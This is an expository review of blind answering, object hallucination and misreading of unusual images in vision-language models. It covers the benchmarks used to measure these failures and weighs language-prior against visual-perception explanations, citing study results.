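# Blind answering, object hallucination and unusual images in multimodal models

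## The three failures and how they are measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Its answers usually fit the image, but when they don't, the error often takes one of three forms. In blind answering, the model answers a question about an image as if it had used the image, although the image is missing or has no effect on the answer. In object hallucination, the model is given an image and reports an object that isn't in it. The third failure is misreading unusual images, which differ from those the model learned from. For example, a model may count four legs on a dog pictured with five.

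In all three failures, the wrong answer tends to be the one a person would guess from the question alone. This suggests a common cause, but there could also be three separate faults, since almost any failure to use an image would produce a sensible guess. Telling these two explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the models work and what the tests for each failure measure.

### From image to answer

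A multimodal model usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model (*Vision Inference Former*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. The connector, often just a linear layer or a small neural network, maps these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question's word vectors as one sequence, as it would any other text. As *LatentLens* (2026) describes, the text positions can draw on the image positions through attention, which lets one position in a sequence take in information from others. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

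Some models depart from this plan. For example, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence and brings it in through separate attention layers (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*).

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides the training of multimodal models into three steps. First, the encoder learns from images and the language model learns separately from text. Training on pairs of images and captions then aligns the two, so that the language model can caption a picture. During alignment, developers commonly adjust only the connector and leave the language model frozen, according to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Finally, developers fine-tune the combined model on questions and instructions about images. It learns by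 predicting the next token of a reference answer.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* that the language model brings knowledge from text collections several orders of magnitude larger than the image-text data used for fine-tuning. In the usual design, a sequence with no image vectors is still a valid input, so the model can compute a next-token distribution from the question alone. The answer this text-only distribution favours is the language prior.

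### What separates the failures

To test blind answering, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked Gemini-3-Pro for the number on a licence plate without attaching a photograph. The model answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. The same thing can happen to an ordinary user whose upload fails without warning. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. On their account, a hallucination adds ungrounded detail to an otherwise real situation, while a mirage invents the situation itself by assuming there is an image to describe. A mirage can also be correct. If a model is asked how many legs the dog in a missing photograph has, the answer "four" will usually be right.

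An object hallucination, by contrast, is always false of the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning system that described a photograph of a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," although there was no fork. A separate model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, whereas a model that predicted the next word from the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

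Luo and colleagues illustrate misread unusual images with a ring-shaped soccer ball. A model asked for the ball's shape may answer "sphere". This need not be blind answering or object hallucination, since the ball is present and the question is about it. The model identifies the right object but gets its shape wrong. The definitions classify inputs and outputs rather than causes, and the categories can still overlap. If a model reports a nonexistent fork in an odd picture of a dinner held underwater, the error is both an object hallucination and a misread unusual image, and a model that ignored the picture altogether would give the same answer.

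### Measuring object hallucination

The older of the two standard measures is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for image captions. It has two versions:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One system in the study captioned a photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The photograph showed the woman and the phone but no bench, so the caption scores 0.33 on CHAIRi and 1 on CHAIRs.

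The measure covers only the 80 object types labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A synonym list maps words such as "player" to "person", and a separate rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Rohrbach and colleagues combined the object labels with captions written by people to decide what is in each picture, because each source has gaps. Annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see. Using either source alone caused too many objects to be wrongly counted as hallucinated.

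CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length. Li and colleagues prompted LLaVA, an early open model, with two nearly equivalent instructions. The share of captions containing a hallucinated object was 32.7% when they asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", which also made the average caption about 40% longer. Longer captions tend to mention more objects, and each one could be wrong. A model can therefore score well by leaving objects out. InstructBLIP, which had the lowest rates in that comparison, also wrote the shortest captions.

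To get around this, Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces free description with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" In its original form it used 500 MSCOCO images and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

- random: any object that is not in the image
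- popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image lacks
- adversarial: absent objects that most often appear together with the objects that are present

If a photograph shows a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, the adversarial procedure is likely to produce a question about the mouse. A gap between random and adversarial scores therefore indicates how much a model relies on which objects usually appear together. InstructBLIP, the best performer in 2023, answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

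Those figures are out of date, but the test is still in use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with three image collections and 27,000 question-answer pairs. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses the same three kinds of absent object.

POPE scores can also mislead, because half of the correct answers are "yes" and a model that always answers "yes" therefore gets 50% accuracy. The same model gets about 67 on the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes". That score looks respectable to a reader who doesn't know this baseline. One of the 2023 models always answered "yes" on the popular and adversarial questions, and two others came close. Li and colleagues therefore report the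 proportion of "yes" answers beside the scores. They also checked that the answers match what models write when not asked about specific objects. Of 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "no", none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did.

### Measuring blind answering

A simple test for blind answering is to remove the image and measure how accuracy changes. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*. The models' accuracy on POPE was between 0.94 and 0.98 with the image and between 0.50 and 0.57 without it. So the models needed the image to do well on POPE, and the question text contains few clues to the answers.

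A model with an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level, may still be answering blindly, because it can reach that score while giving a firm "yes" or "no" to every question about a picture it never received. Lan and colleagues gave the models an explicit "unknown" option. With the image removed, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Under heavy random noise, however, two of those six chose "unknown" in about 80% of cases, so a test with no image and a test with a useless image can give opposite impressions of the same model.

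Accuracy without images can be well above chance on other benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues express this as a mirage score, a model's accuracy on a benchmark without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (about 44%) without images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of about 71%.

Part of any mirage score is luck, so that number does not mean that 71% of the model's performance has nothing to do with vision. In tests by Lan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.96 on POPE with the image and 0.50 without it, which gives a mirage score of 52% even though its answers without the image were no better than guesses. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of answer options are therefore not comparable without a correction for guessing. For MicroVQA and several other benchmarks, Asadi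 and colleagues also told the model that it must select exactly one answer, so a model that followed instructions could not decline. The mirage score is good evidence of how far a benchmark's text gives away its answers, but weaker evidence of what a model would do if it were free to object.

The mirage rate is the share of questions without valid image evidence that a model answers as if it had that evidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Asadi and colleagues measured it with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. They sent each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the responses, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The frontier models they tested had an average mirage rate above 60%.

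A judge that reads only the response is adequate when the model receives no image. It can misjudge responses to a wrong image, because a sentence such as "the film shows a clear left lung" may describe the image the model received. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave their judge a caption of each image the model received. They tested each question with its correct image, an all-black image, a genuine image from the same domain and one from another domain. A response to any of the last three counts as a mirage unless it acknowledges the problem or, where the image is unrelated, describes what that image shows. A judge without the captions gave results that agreed in direction.

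Studies also differ in the denominator they use. Ahmed and colleagues divide by the number of invalid inputs only, while Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, divide by all inputs. A quarter of their test inputs carry the correct image, so the highest possible score is 75%, for a system that answers everything. Their 14 models ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Multiplying by 4/3 converts these scores into rates over invalid inputs, which gives 76% to 100%. Ahmed and colleagues report 45% to 88% for untrained versions of their own models. The worst models in *Detect Before You Leap* therefore answered essentially every invalid input, but without the conversion they would appear to behave better than the worst models in the other study. The two studies also use different prompts and judges, so only large gaps between their results deserve much weight.

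A model that refused every question would have a mirage rate of zero. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also report false abstention, the share of questions that a model declines even though the supplied image supports an answer.

### What makes an image unusual

The third failure has no single standard test, partly because "unusual" covers several different things. An image is unusual if it is unlikely given the images a model learned from. Researchers can rarely inspect those images, so they rely on proxies. For example, Luo and colleagues built their test images around what people expect.

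An image may be unusual only in its style, as when a pencil sketch or a mosaic shows an ordinary bus.

Corruption degrades an image through blur, noise or missing areas. It varies in severity, and the most extreme case is a blank image. When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each image, accuracy on POPE fell to between 0.76 and 0.81, well below the results with intact images and well above those with no image.

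A rare combination puts familiar objects together in a way that the training data seldom or never did. An early experiment in the 2018 captioning study tested this with a split of MSCOCO in which no pair of objects appears in both the training and the test captions. For one well-performing system of the time, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% on the ordinary split to 11.3% on this one. The only system that improved had an unfair advantage because its object detector had already been trained on images from the test set.

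Finally, an image may contradict a fact, as the ring-shaped ball and the five-legged dog do. Researchers call these counterfactual images. They conflict with something the words of the question already imply, whereas a rare combination is only improbable.

An image can be unusual in both style and content, which makes results hard to interpret. If a model miscounts the legs on a cartoon of a five-legged dog, either could be the cause. Luo and colleagues found that more realistic versions of their counterfactual images could be harder for models, so unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the errors on such images.

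A wrong image, meaning a genuine image other than the one the question is about, belongs to none of these types. If a hospital system attaches another patient's chest X-ray to a question, the film may be sharp, typical and just like thousands in the training data, but it doesn't match the question. Sometimes there may be no fault at all, because the substitute happens to show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues audited 3,000 same-domain substitutions and found two that plausibly did. Their human annotators also had trouble with same-domain substitutions, disagreeing on 46 of 140 cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

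### An illustration in odds

A version of Bayes' rule shows how one tendency could produce all three failures. It compares two possible answers:

posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the visual evidence

The prior odds are how much more probable one answer is than the other given the question alone. The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the image changes those odds, and it is 1 to 1 when the image makes no difference. The posterior odds are the product of the two. Vision-language models do not perform this multiplication as a separate step, and the numbers below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

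In the example of the dog with five legs, a model might favour "four" over "five" by 99 to 1 before it receives the image. If the image is fairly clear and supports "five" by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 99 ÷ 20, or about 5 to 1 in favour of "four". The model still answers "four", even though the image reduced the odds by a factor of 20.

If we replace the picture with a blank one, the evidence favors neither answer (1 to 1), so the odds stay at 99 to 1 for "four". A model that reports its most probable answer will give the same reply as before, with more confidence.

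In the dinner scene, suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of a fork being on the table. There is no fork in the photograph, but forks are small and often half hidden, so the evidence against one is only 2 to 1. The combined odds still favor a fork by 2 to 1, so the model answers "yes" and hallucinates an object.

The same priors help models answer correctly on ordinary images. Suppose that 99 of every 100 dogs pictured have four legs and one has five, and that the visual evidence has odds of 20 to 1 of being right, so it is wrong in about one picture in 21. A model that used only the evidence would miscount about five dogs in a hundred. A model that also used the prior would answer "four" every time and be wrong once. Likewise, if four in five dinner tables have a fork, always answering "yes" is right 80% of the time, while following evidence with odds of 2 to 1 is right only about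 67% of the time. Counterfactual images and the adversarial questions in POPE test cases where the usual answer is false, so a model can have a high error rate on them even if its prior improves its accuracy overall.

The formula has no term for whether the image is the one the question is about. A clear photograph of somebody else's four-legged dog therefore counts as strong evidence for "four". The arithmetic is correct, and the posterior odds come out at nearly 2,000 to 1, even though the photograph shows the wrong animal.

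The formula also leaves open why the model gets the five-legged dog wrong. The prior may be too strong, or the evidence may be too weak. Weakening the prior from 99 to 1 to 9 to 1, or using a better encoder that strengthens the evidence from 20 to 1 to 200 to 1, would each make "five" the winner by about 2 to 1, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which quantity was at fault. The two repairs would have different side effects, because a weaker prior would also let an occasional misreading of a normal dog produce the answer "five". Neither repair helps with a blank image, since a prior of 9 to 1 still yields "four" and a better encoder has nothing to encode. The model should respond that the input does not support an answer, but a comparison between "four" and "five" does not include that option.

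## The view that language priors cause all three

One explanation for all three failures is that a vision-language model learns which answers are usual, from text and from the questions and captions in its training data, and then gives those answers too much weight relative to the image. Such a model would answer without an image, add objects that usually appear in similar scenes, and miss whatever is unusual in a picture. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs. The open model LLaVA-1.5-13B answered that there were seven dwarfs, both with the picture and without it.

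This view can explain all three failures without a defect in the encoder or a separate account of missing images. It predicts that a model's wrong answers will be the ones that the words alone suggest, and that they will be more frequent where the usual answer is false. Researchers were testing both predictions years before large language models became part of these systems.

### Pairing each question with two answers

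The early work concerned visual question answering (VQA), in which a system receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. The main dataset, also called VQA, had about 614,000 questions that people wrote about 204,000 photographs. Many of the answers were easy to guess. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a system could score 87% by answering "yes" without reading the rest. One reason is that the people writing the questions could see the photograph, and they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one in it.

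Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second photograph for every question. They showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. The enlarged dataset is VQA v2. A system that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it must get at least one wrong.

They then took systems trained on the old dataset and tested them on the new one. The accuracy of MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and that of a system that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB's lead over the question-only system stayed at 12 to 13 points, which suggests that the image contributed about as much as before and that the accuracy MCB lost had come from the words. Retraining MCB on the full balanced dataset, which is about twice as large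 as the old one, brought its accuracy back up to 59.1%.

The balancing was incomplete because, for 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 similar ones. Sometimes the object was too small for the similar photographs to include it. In other cases the usual answer was almost always true, as with the colour of a banana. VQA v2 therefore weakened many moderate priors but left in place some of the strongest, which counterfactual images are designed to contradict.

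### Changing the answers between training and test

In VQA v2, the answers still had similar frequencies in training and testing, so a system that learned the usual answers still benefited from them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data to remove that benefit. They grouped the questions by opening words and correct answer, so that "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" shared a group with "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The photographs in both sets come from the same collection, and 99% of the distinct question words in the VQA-CP v2 test set, excluding words such as "is" and "the", also occur in training.

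Every system they tried lost a large part of its accuracy (all figures are percentages):

| System | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 35.1 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| NMN | 51.6 | 27.5 | 73.4 | 38.9 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 | 41.0 |

The yes/no results are the best evidence here for the language-prior view. A system that guessed at random would get about half of these questions right, and all four systems did worse. Poor vision alone can't produce a score below chance, so something must have biased the systems towards the wrong answer, and the learned prior is the obvious candidate.

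The size of the losses is harder to interpret. Because whole groups moved together, the correct answer to a certain type of question might always be "no" in training and always "yes" in the test. Learning to answer "no" was reasonable given that training data. VQA-CP shows that these systems learn and use priors, but it doesn't show that the priors of a normally trained system are stronger than they should be. Visual processing also seems to have affected the losses. The simplest system that used images fell furthest, from 51.6% to 19.7%, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that more powerful visual processing may have partly protected the others.

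### Repairs that did not depend on the image

VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a system relied too much on the question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, soon raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points each. Both trained a system to base its answers on the parts of the photograph that people considered relevant, and the systems seemed to have learned to do so.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked this by training the systems to focus on the wrong image regions. Their baseline scored 40.1% on the VQA-CP test set. HINT scored 48.2% with the human guidance, 48.0% when they inverted the guidance to favour irrelevant regions, and 48.1% when they chose regions at random. SCR scored 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1% under the same three conditions. They then replaced the regions with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards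 zero, whether the system was right or wrong. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9%.

Their explanation is that all of these methods made the systems fit the training data less closely, so the systems retained less of its pattern of usual answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%. A looser fit improves test accuracy when the test reverses the usual answers but reduces it otherwise. On ordinary VQA v2 questions, HINT with human guidance reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Even when HINT answered a VQA-CP question correctly, the region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant only about 30% of the time.

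Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a more general problem. Answers that are common in the VQA-CP training set are rare in its test set, and vice versa. Most published methods exploited this, deliberately or not. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so many developers tuned their systems on the test set, which favours any setting that happens to reverse the training answers. To show how little the scores could mean, Teney and colleagues built baselines that were useless by design. One ignored the image and drew answers at random, in inverse proportion to their frequency in training. Another used an ordinary system but always discarded its top answer. They report that the random baseline beat the best published results on some types of question.

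These findings support part of the language-prior view. Weakening the prior raised accuracy by about 8 points with no sign of better vision, so the prior must have caused some of the errors. But the improved systems still weren't using the image properly. When a test makes the usual answer wrong, a system can score as well by avoiding that answer as by using the image.

### Captions and the preceding words

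The VQA experiments mostly concern blind answering. For object hallucination, the early evidence comes from the captioning study by Rohrbach and colleagues, whose example of the hallucinated fork appears above. They defined two scores for the object words in a caption. Image consistency is the probability that an image-only classifier gives to the word. Language consistency is 1 divided by the word's rank in the predictions of a language model given only the preceding words. "Fork" ranked first, so its language consistency is 1.

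Rohrbach and colleagues then removed the components of one captioning system step by step and compared the five resulting versions. The errors of versions that hallucinated more tended to agree with the language model, while those of versions that hallucinated less agreed more with the image classifier. As one version trained, its errors became less like the language model's and more like the classifier's. The hallucinated objects were also consistent with language priors. Most systems hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, often after the word "sitting" or "top", and hallucinated sinks often followed "kitchen".

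Most systems hallucinated more on the split with new object pairs, and agreement with the image classifier fell. Agreement with the language model was similar across the five versions, which Rohrbach and colleagues suggest may be because language heavily biased all of them. The language-prior view predicts this pattern for rare combinations. When the researchers held certain objects out of training entirely, one system hallucinated in 12.1% of its captions, slightly more than on the new pairs.

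However, the errors came to resemble the language model's predictions because the system had less visual information, not because the experiment made the prior stronger. The changes that raised hallucination most were the ones that removed visual information. Removing the attention mechanism raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.8% to 14.2%, and also removing the spatial layout of the image features raised it to 25.7%. Simplifying the language side after that, from two recurrent layers to one, didn't change the share.

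Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, varied the visual side more directly by attaching different image encoders to the same design of text decoder. Replacing a small encoder with a larger one of the same family, which also divided the image into finer patches, reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 17.9% to 11.6% on familiar photographs and from 46.8% to 33.5% on photographs of unfamiliar objects. If priors were the only cause, a better encoder shouldn't have helped this much. But changes in training also had large effects. In a different captioning system, a final stage of training that rewarded similarity to reference captions raised the rate on unfamiliar objects from 21.2% to 32.1%. Dai and colleagues suspect that this reward favors plausible phrases over accurate ones.

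### Answers with and without the image

The systems in those studies are long out of date. Ren and colleagues brought the question to a model of the current design, although LLaVA-1.5 is itself an old one by 2026. They put the random questions from POPE to the 7B version and recorded its probabilities for the next token twice, once with the image and question and once with the question alone. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

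D(p‖q) = the sum, over all possible tokens, of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of a token with the image and q is its probability without the image. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average was 1.20 for questions where the model did not hallucinate, as Ren and colleagues use the term, and 0.46 for questions where it did. With p and q swapped, the averages were 0.58 and 0.28. The image changed the model's predictions much less when the model hallucinated.

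Ren and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, which comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. For each failed question, they compared CLIP's vector for the image with its vector for the phrase "A photo of a [object]". In 83% of cases, this comparison correctly determined whether the object was present. They conclude that the encoder generally detects the objects correctly and that the language model's priors then override it.

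That conclusion goes further than their results support. Besides the 83.0% accuracy, they report that the object was present in 83.7% of the cases where the check found one (precision), and that the check found 98.3% of the objects that were present (recall). Together, these figures imply that about 816 of every 1,000 failed questions concern objects that were in the image, and only 184 concern objects that were not. LLaVA's scores on the test give nearly the same proportions for all its wrong answers. So the "hallucination" group appears to contain every error, and in about four fifths of them the model denied an object that was present.

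The CLIP check classified the object as present in about 156 of the 184 or so true hallucinations and rejected only 28, or 15%. It classified the object as present in about 96% of the whole sample, and always answering "present" would have been right 82% of the time, almost as often as CLIP. The result therefore gives no good reason to think that the encoder detected the absence of the objects LLaVA hallucinated. It doesn't prove that the encoder was at fault either, because a different similarity threshold might separate the cases better, and comparing two vectors doesn't use all the information in an encoder's output.

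The comparison of distributions is less affected, but it mostly describes errors in general rather than object hallucination. It also does not show whether the words alone pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". Given only the question, LLaVA answered "yes" for about 45% of the objects that were present and 50% of those that were absent, so it had no overall tendency to answer "yes". It would help to know whether, without the image, the model had favoured "yes" for the absent objects that it later hallucinated.

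In an appendix, Ren and colleagues define hallucination as an answer that is almost independent of the image once the question is known. Hallucination then means a small divergence by definition, so finding one can't be evidence about what causes hallucination. The definition also includes blind answers that happen to be correct, and it excludes errors where a model uses the image but mistakes a spoon for a fork.

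### Why the image had little influence

If the divergence is small whenever a model hallucinates, the image had little influence on the answer, but this could happen in several ways. For example, a model might be asked whether there is a fork in a photograph that has none, and give "yes" a probability of 60% from the question alone. If the encoder represents the scene clearly and the model uses that information, the probability of "yes" might fall to 5%, which gives a divergence of about 0.70. If the encoder represents the scene poorly, the probability might fall only to 55%. The model then answers "yes" and the divergence is about 0.005. A model that has an excellent encoder but gives the encoder's output almost no weight could produce the same probability and divergence.

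In the first of these failures, the evidence is weak, and in the second, the language model fails to use strong evidence. Information could also be lost in the connector. Comparing the outputs with and without the image can't distinguish these cases, because all of them have already affected the output. When the image is missing, the divergence between the two outputs is zero by construction. The prior still determines the answer, but there is no evidence for it to outweigh.

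A similar problem affects a result about longer answers. Ren and colleagues found that the average divergence fell from 1.36 at the first token of a description to 0.42 at the thirteenth. This broadly agrees with earlier findings that models rely less on the image as they write, and with Rohrbach and colleagues' finding that hallucinated objects come late in captions, on average at the sixth word of nine. But the text-only run still receives all the words generated so far, which the model chose with the image available. Once a description has mentioned a plate and some broccoli, the text already contains some of the information in the image, so the two distributions would move closer together even if the model continued to use the image fully.

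Visual contrastive decoding (Leng et al., 2024) rests on a related argument. The method compares a model's output for an image with its output for a distorted copy. In the odds formula, distortion moves the visual evidence towards 1 to 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. An answer that stays as probable or becomes more probable as the image gets worse therefore probably comes from the prior. For example, if adding noise to a picture of a table makes a model more confident in the answer "fork", that answer probably came from the prior rather than the picture.

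This is a sensible way to find answers that depend on expectation, but as an argument about causes, it supports the perception view about as well as the language-prior view. The experimenter leaves the prior unchanged and produces the usual answer by damaging the image. The same thing could happen without deliberate damage, for example in a dim photograph with a fork-sized gap. The premise also fails for some models, such as the two that usually chose "unknown" under heavy noise in the tests by Lan and colleagues.

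A better test would establish what a model can recognize in a picture separately from its final answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using sentences with a missing word. In their main example, the sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They called a case biased if the model chose a wrong word from the sentence alone and kept it after receiving the picture. They then asked the model simpler questions about the same picture.

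In biased cases, the four open models correctly confirmed that the picture contained the right activity or object 64% to 93% of the time. But when asked about a misleading alternative, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, they correctly rejected it only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% in cases where the picture had corrected the initial guess. Across 2,839 sentences and five models, the models also gave fewer correct completions when, with only the text, they more strongly preferred their first guess to the right word. Fang and colleagues conclude that the prior can override evidence that the model has recognised.

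This is more direct evidence than the comparison of distributions, but the correct answer was always "yes" when the questions tested recognition and "no" when they tested a misleading alternative. A model that tends to say "yes", as several did on POPE in 2023, would therefore score too high on recognition and too low on rejecting alternatives. That tendency can't easily explain why the same models rejected the alternative 28 to 44 points more often in the corrected cases, but clearer pictures might. The models' recognition scores were also 6 to 14 points higher in those cases, so they saw the pictures that failed to overcome the prior somewhat less well.

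## The view that poor visual perception causes them

The second explanation is that the error starts earlier, when the model perceives the image. *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a toilet and a microwave in which LLaVA-1.5 reported a television. As it produced the word "television", the model attended mainly to the microwave, whose glass panel and white frame make it look like one. This resemblance is a better explanation for the error than expectation, since few people would guess that a room with a toilet has a television.

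Perception can also fail because the encoder loses a detail. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, learned from short and noisy captions. It was trained to tell each image's caption from those of other images. These captions usually differ a lot, so CLIP could often succeed without capturing fine detail. If its vectors for a dinner table are nearly the same with and without a fork, the language model cannot use them to rule out a fork, even if its prior is reasonable.

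### Tracing a hallucinated object to part of the image

LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 vectors, one per patch. Che and colleagues measured which of these the model attends to when it names a real object, using 500 MSCOCO photographs. In layers 10 to 25 of the model's 32, more than 55% of the attention on the image fell inside the box around the object, with the highest share in layer 15. They then used layer 15 to trace where hallucinated words get their information. When the model named a nonexistent laptop, the attention was on a black notebook on a desk. When it named nonexistent apples in a picture of a fruit stand, the attention was on a papaya and some kiwis.

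When Che and colleagues replaced just three of the vectors for the fruit stand with zeros, the model stopped describing apples and oranges, neither of which was there, and mentioned the kiwis instead. They also applied the logit lens, which translates a vector inside a language model into the words it is closest to predicting. It translated the three vectors as "apple" and "orange".

They repeated the experiment on 200 photographs that consistently made LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate. Zeroing the five most attended vectors for each hallucinated object removed 74% of those objects from the new descriptions. Zeroing eight removed about 80%, whereas zeroing the most attended vectors for real objects removed about 10% of the real objects.

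Many hallucinations therefore depend on a few small parts of the image. The contrast with real objects is harder to interpret. A real bus may cover dozens of patches, so zeroing eight of them leaves most of the bus in place. The real objects that disappeared were mostly small or at the edge of the picture, which fits this explanation.

One of the examples also doesn't fit the idea of visual resemblance. When the model mentioned a nonexistent baseball glove, all its attention was on a baseball, which looks nothing like a glove. The model may have recognised the ball correctly and added the glove because the two often appear together. Attention can show which part of an image a word depends on, but not whether the model misperceived that part.

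Che and colleagues also tried to locate the fault within the model by deleting the same patches at three different stages. Without deletion, 49.6% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object. The rate fell to 39.0% when they deleted patches from the image itself, 40.4% from the encoder's output and 38.8% from the language model's input. They conclude that the bias comes from the image and has little to do with the encoder or the connector. But similar results at all three stages are also compatible with a faulty encoder. If the encoder makes a microwave look like a television, removing the microwave from the picture also prevents the error.

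### Assigning hallucinations to causes

Che and colleagues go on to estimate that visual bias accounts for 80% of hallucination changes, language priors for 8.6% and other factors for 11.4%. The method has three steps:

- They add noise to the 200 photographs until little of the visual information is left, and ask for new descriptions. They attribute the 80% of hallucinated objects that disappear to visual bias.
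- They check which of the remaining 20% also survive when they zero the most attended vectors of the original image. About 43% do, and 43% of 20% is 8.6%. They attribute these to language priors.
- They assign the rest, 11.4%, to other factors.

The method treats a factor as the dominant cause if changing it makes an object disappear. However, noise removes everything the image contributes, including the information that a prior works with. Suppose a model correctly recognises a table and a plate, and adds a fork because forks usually go with them. Under heavy noise it can no longer recognise the table, so nothing prompts it to mention a fork. The method would count this fork as visual bias, although the model recognised everything on the table correctly and the mistake came from its prior.

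Noise changes the text as well. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions became shorter, and shortening alone tends to reduce hallucination. A different opening sentence also changes what the model is likely to write next.

The noisy images produced many new hallucinations, which soon outnumbered the surviving ones. Che and colleagues take this as further evidence of visual bias, but the model's priors are an obvious source of objects when the image is mostly noise. The percentages don't include these new objects. The 80% is good evidence that most hallucinations in this sample depended on the image in some way, but the 8.6% is not a reliable estimate of how much priors contribute. It covers only objects that the model names almost regardless of what it is shown, in photographs chosen because they mislead one particular model.

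### Changing the quality of the visual signal

A more direct test is to make the visual signal better or worse and measure the errors. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and averaged its accuracy over the random, popular and adversarial questions in POPE:

| Change to the visual signal | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
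| Image reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

The last row is the most informative, since almost any model would do worse with damaged pictures. The stronger encoder removed about one in seven of the errors. It should have made little difference if the original encoder already supplied all the evidence the model needed and the prior overrode it. Jing and colleagues got a smaller improvement by giving CLIP extra training on captions with objects inserted or removed. With the retrained encoder, LLaVA-7B gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on the three kinds of POPE question.

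Some of the difference between encoders may come from other parts of the model. The three encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so each needs its own connector. Xu and colleagues do not say how they trained the new connectors or whether they retrained the language model. They also use "hallucination" both for reporting an absent object and for overlooking a present one, and POPE accuracy counts both as errors. Noise could therefore reduce accuracy a great deal just by making the model overlook objects.

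Even a perfectly controlled version of this experiment would not rule out the language-prior view, because stronger evidence overcomes a prior more often whether or not the prior is too strong. The interventions show that better perception would prevent some errors, but not that poor perception is what distinguishes a model that hallucinates from one that doesn't.

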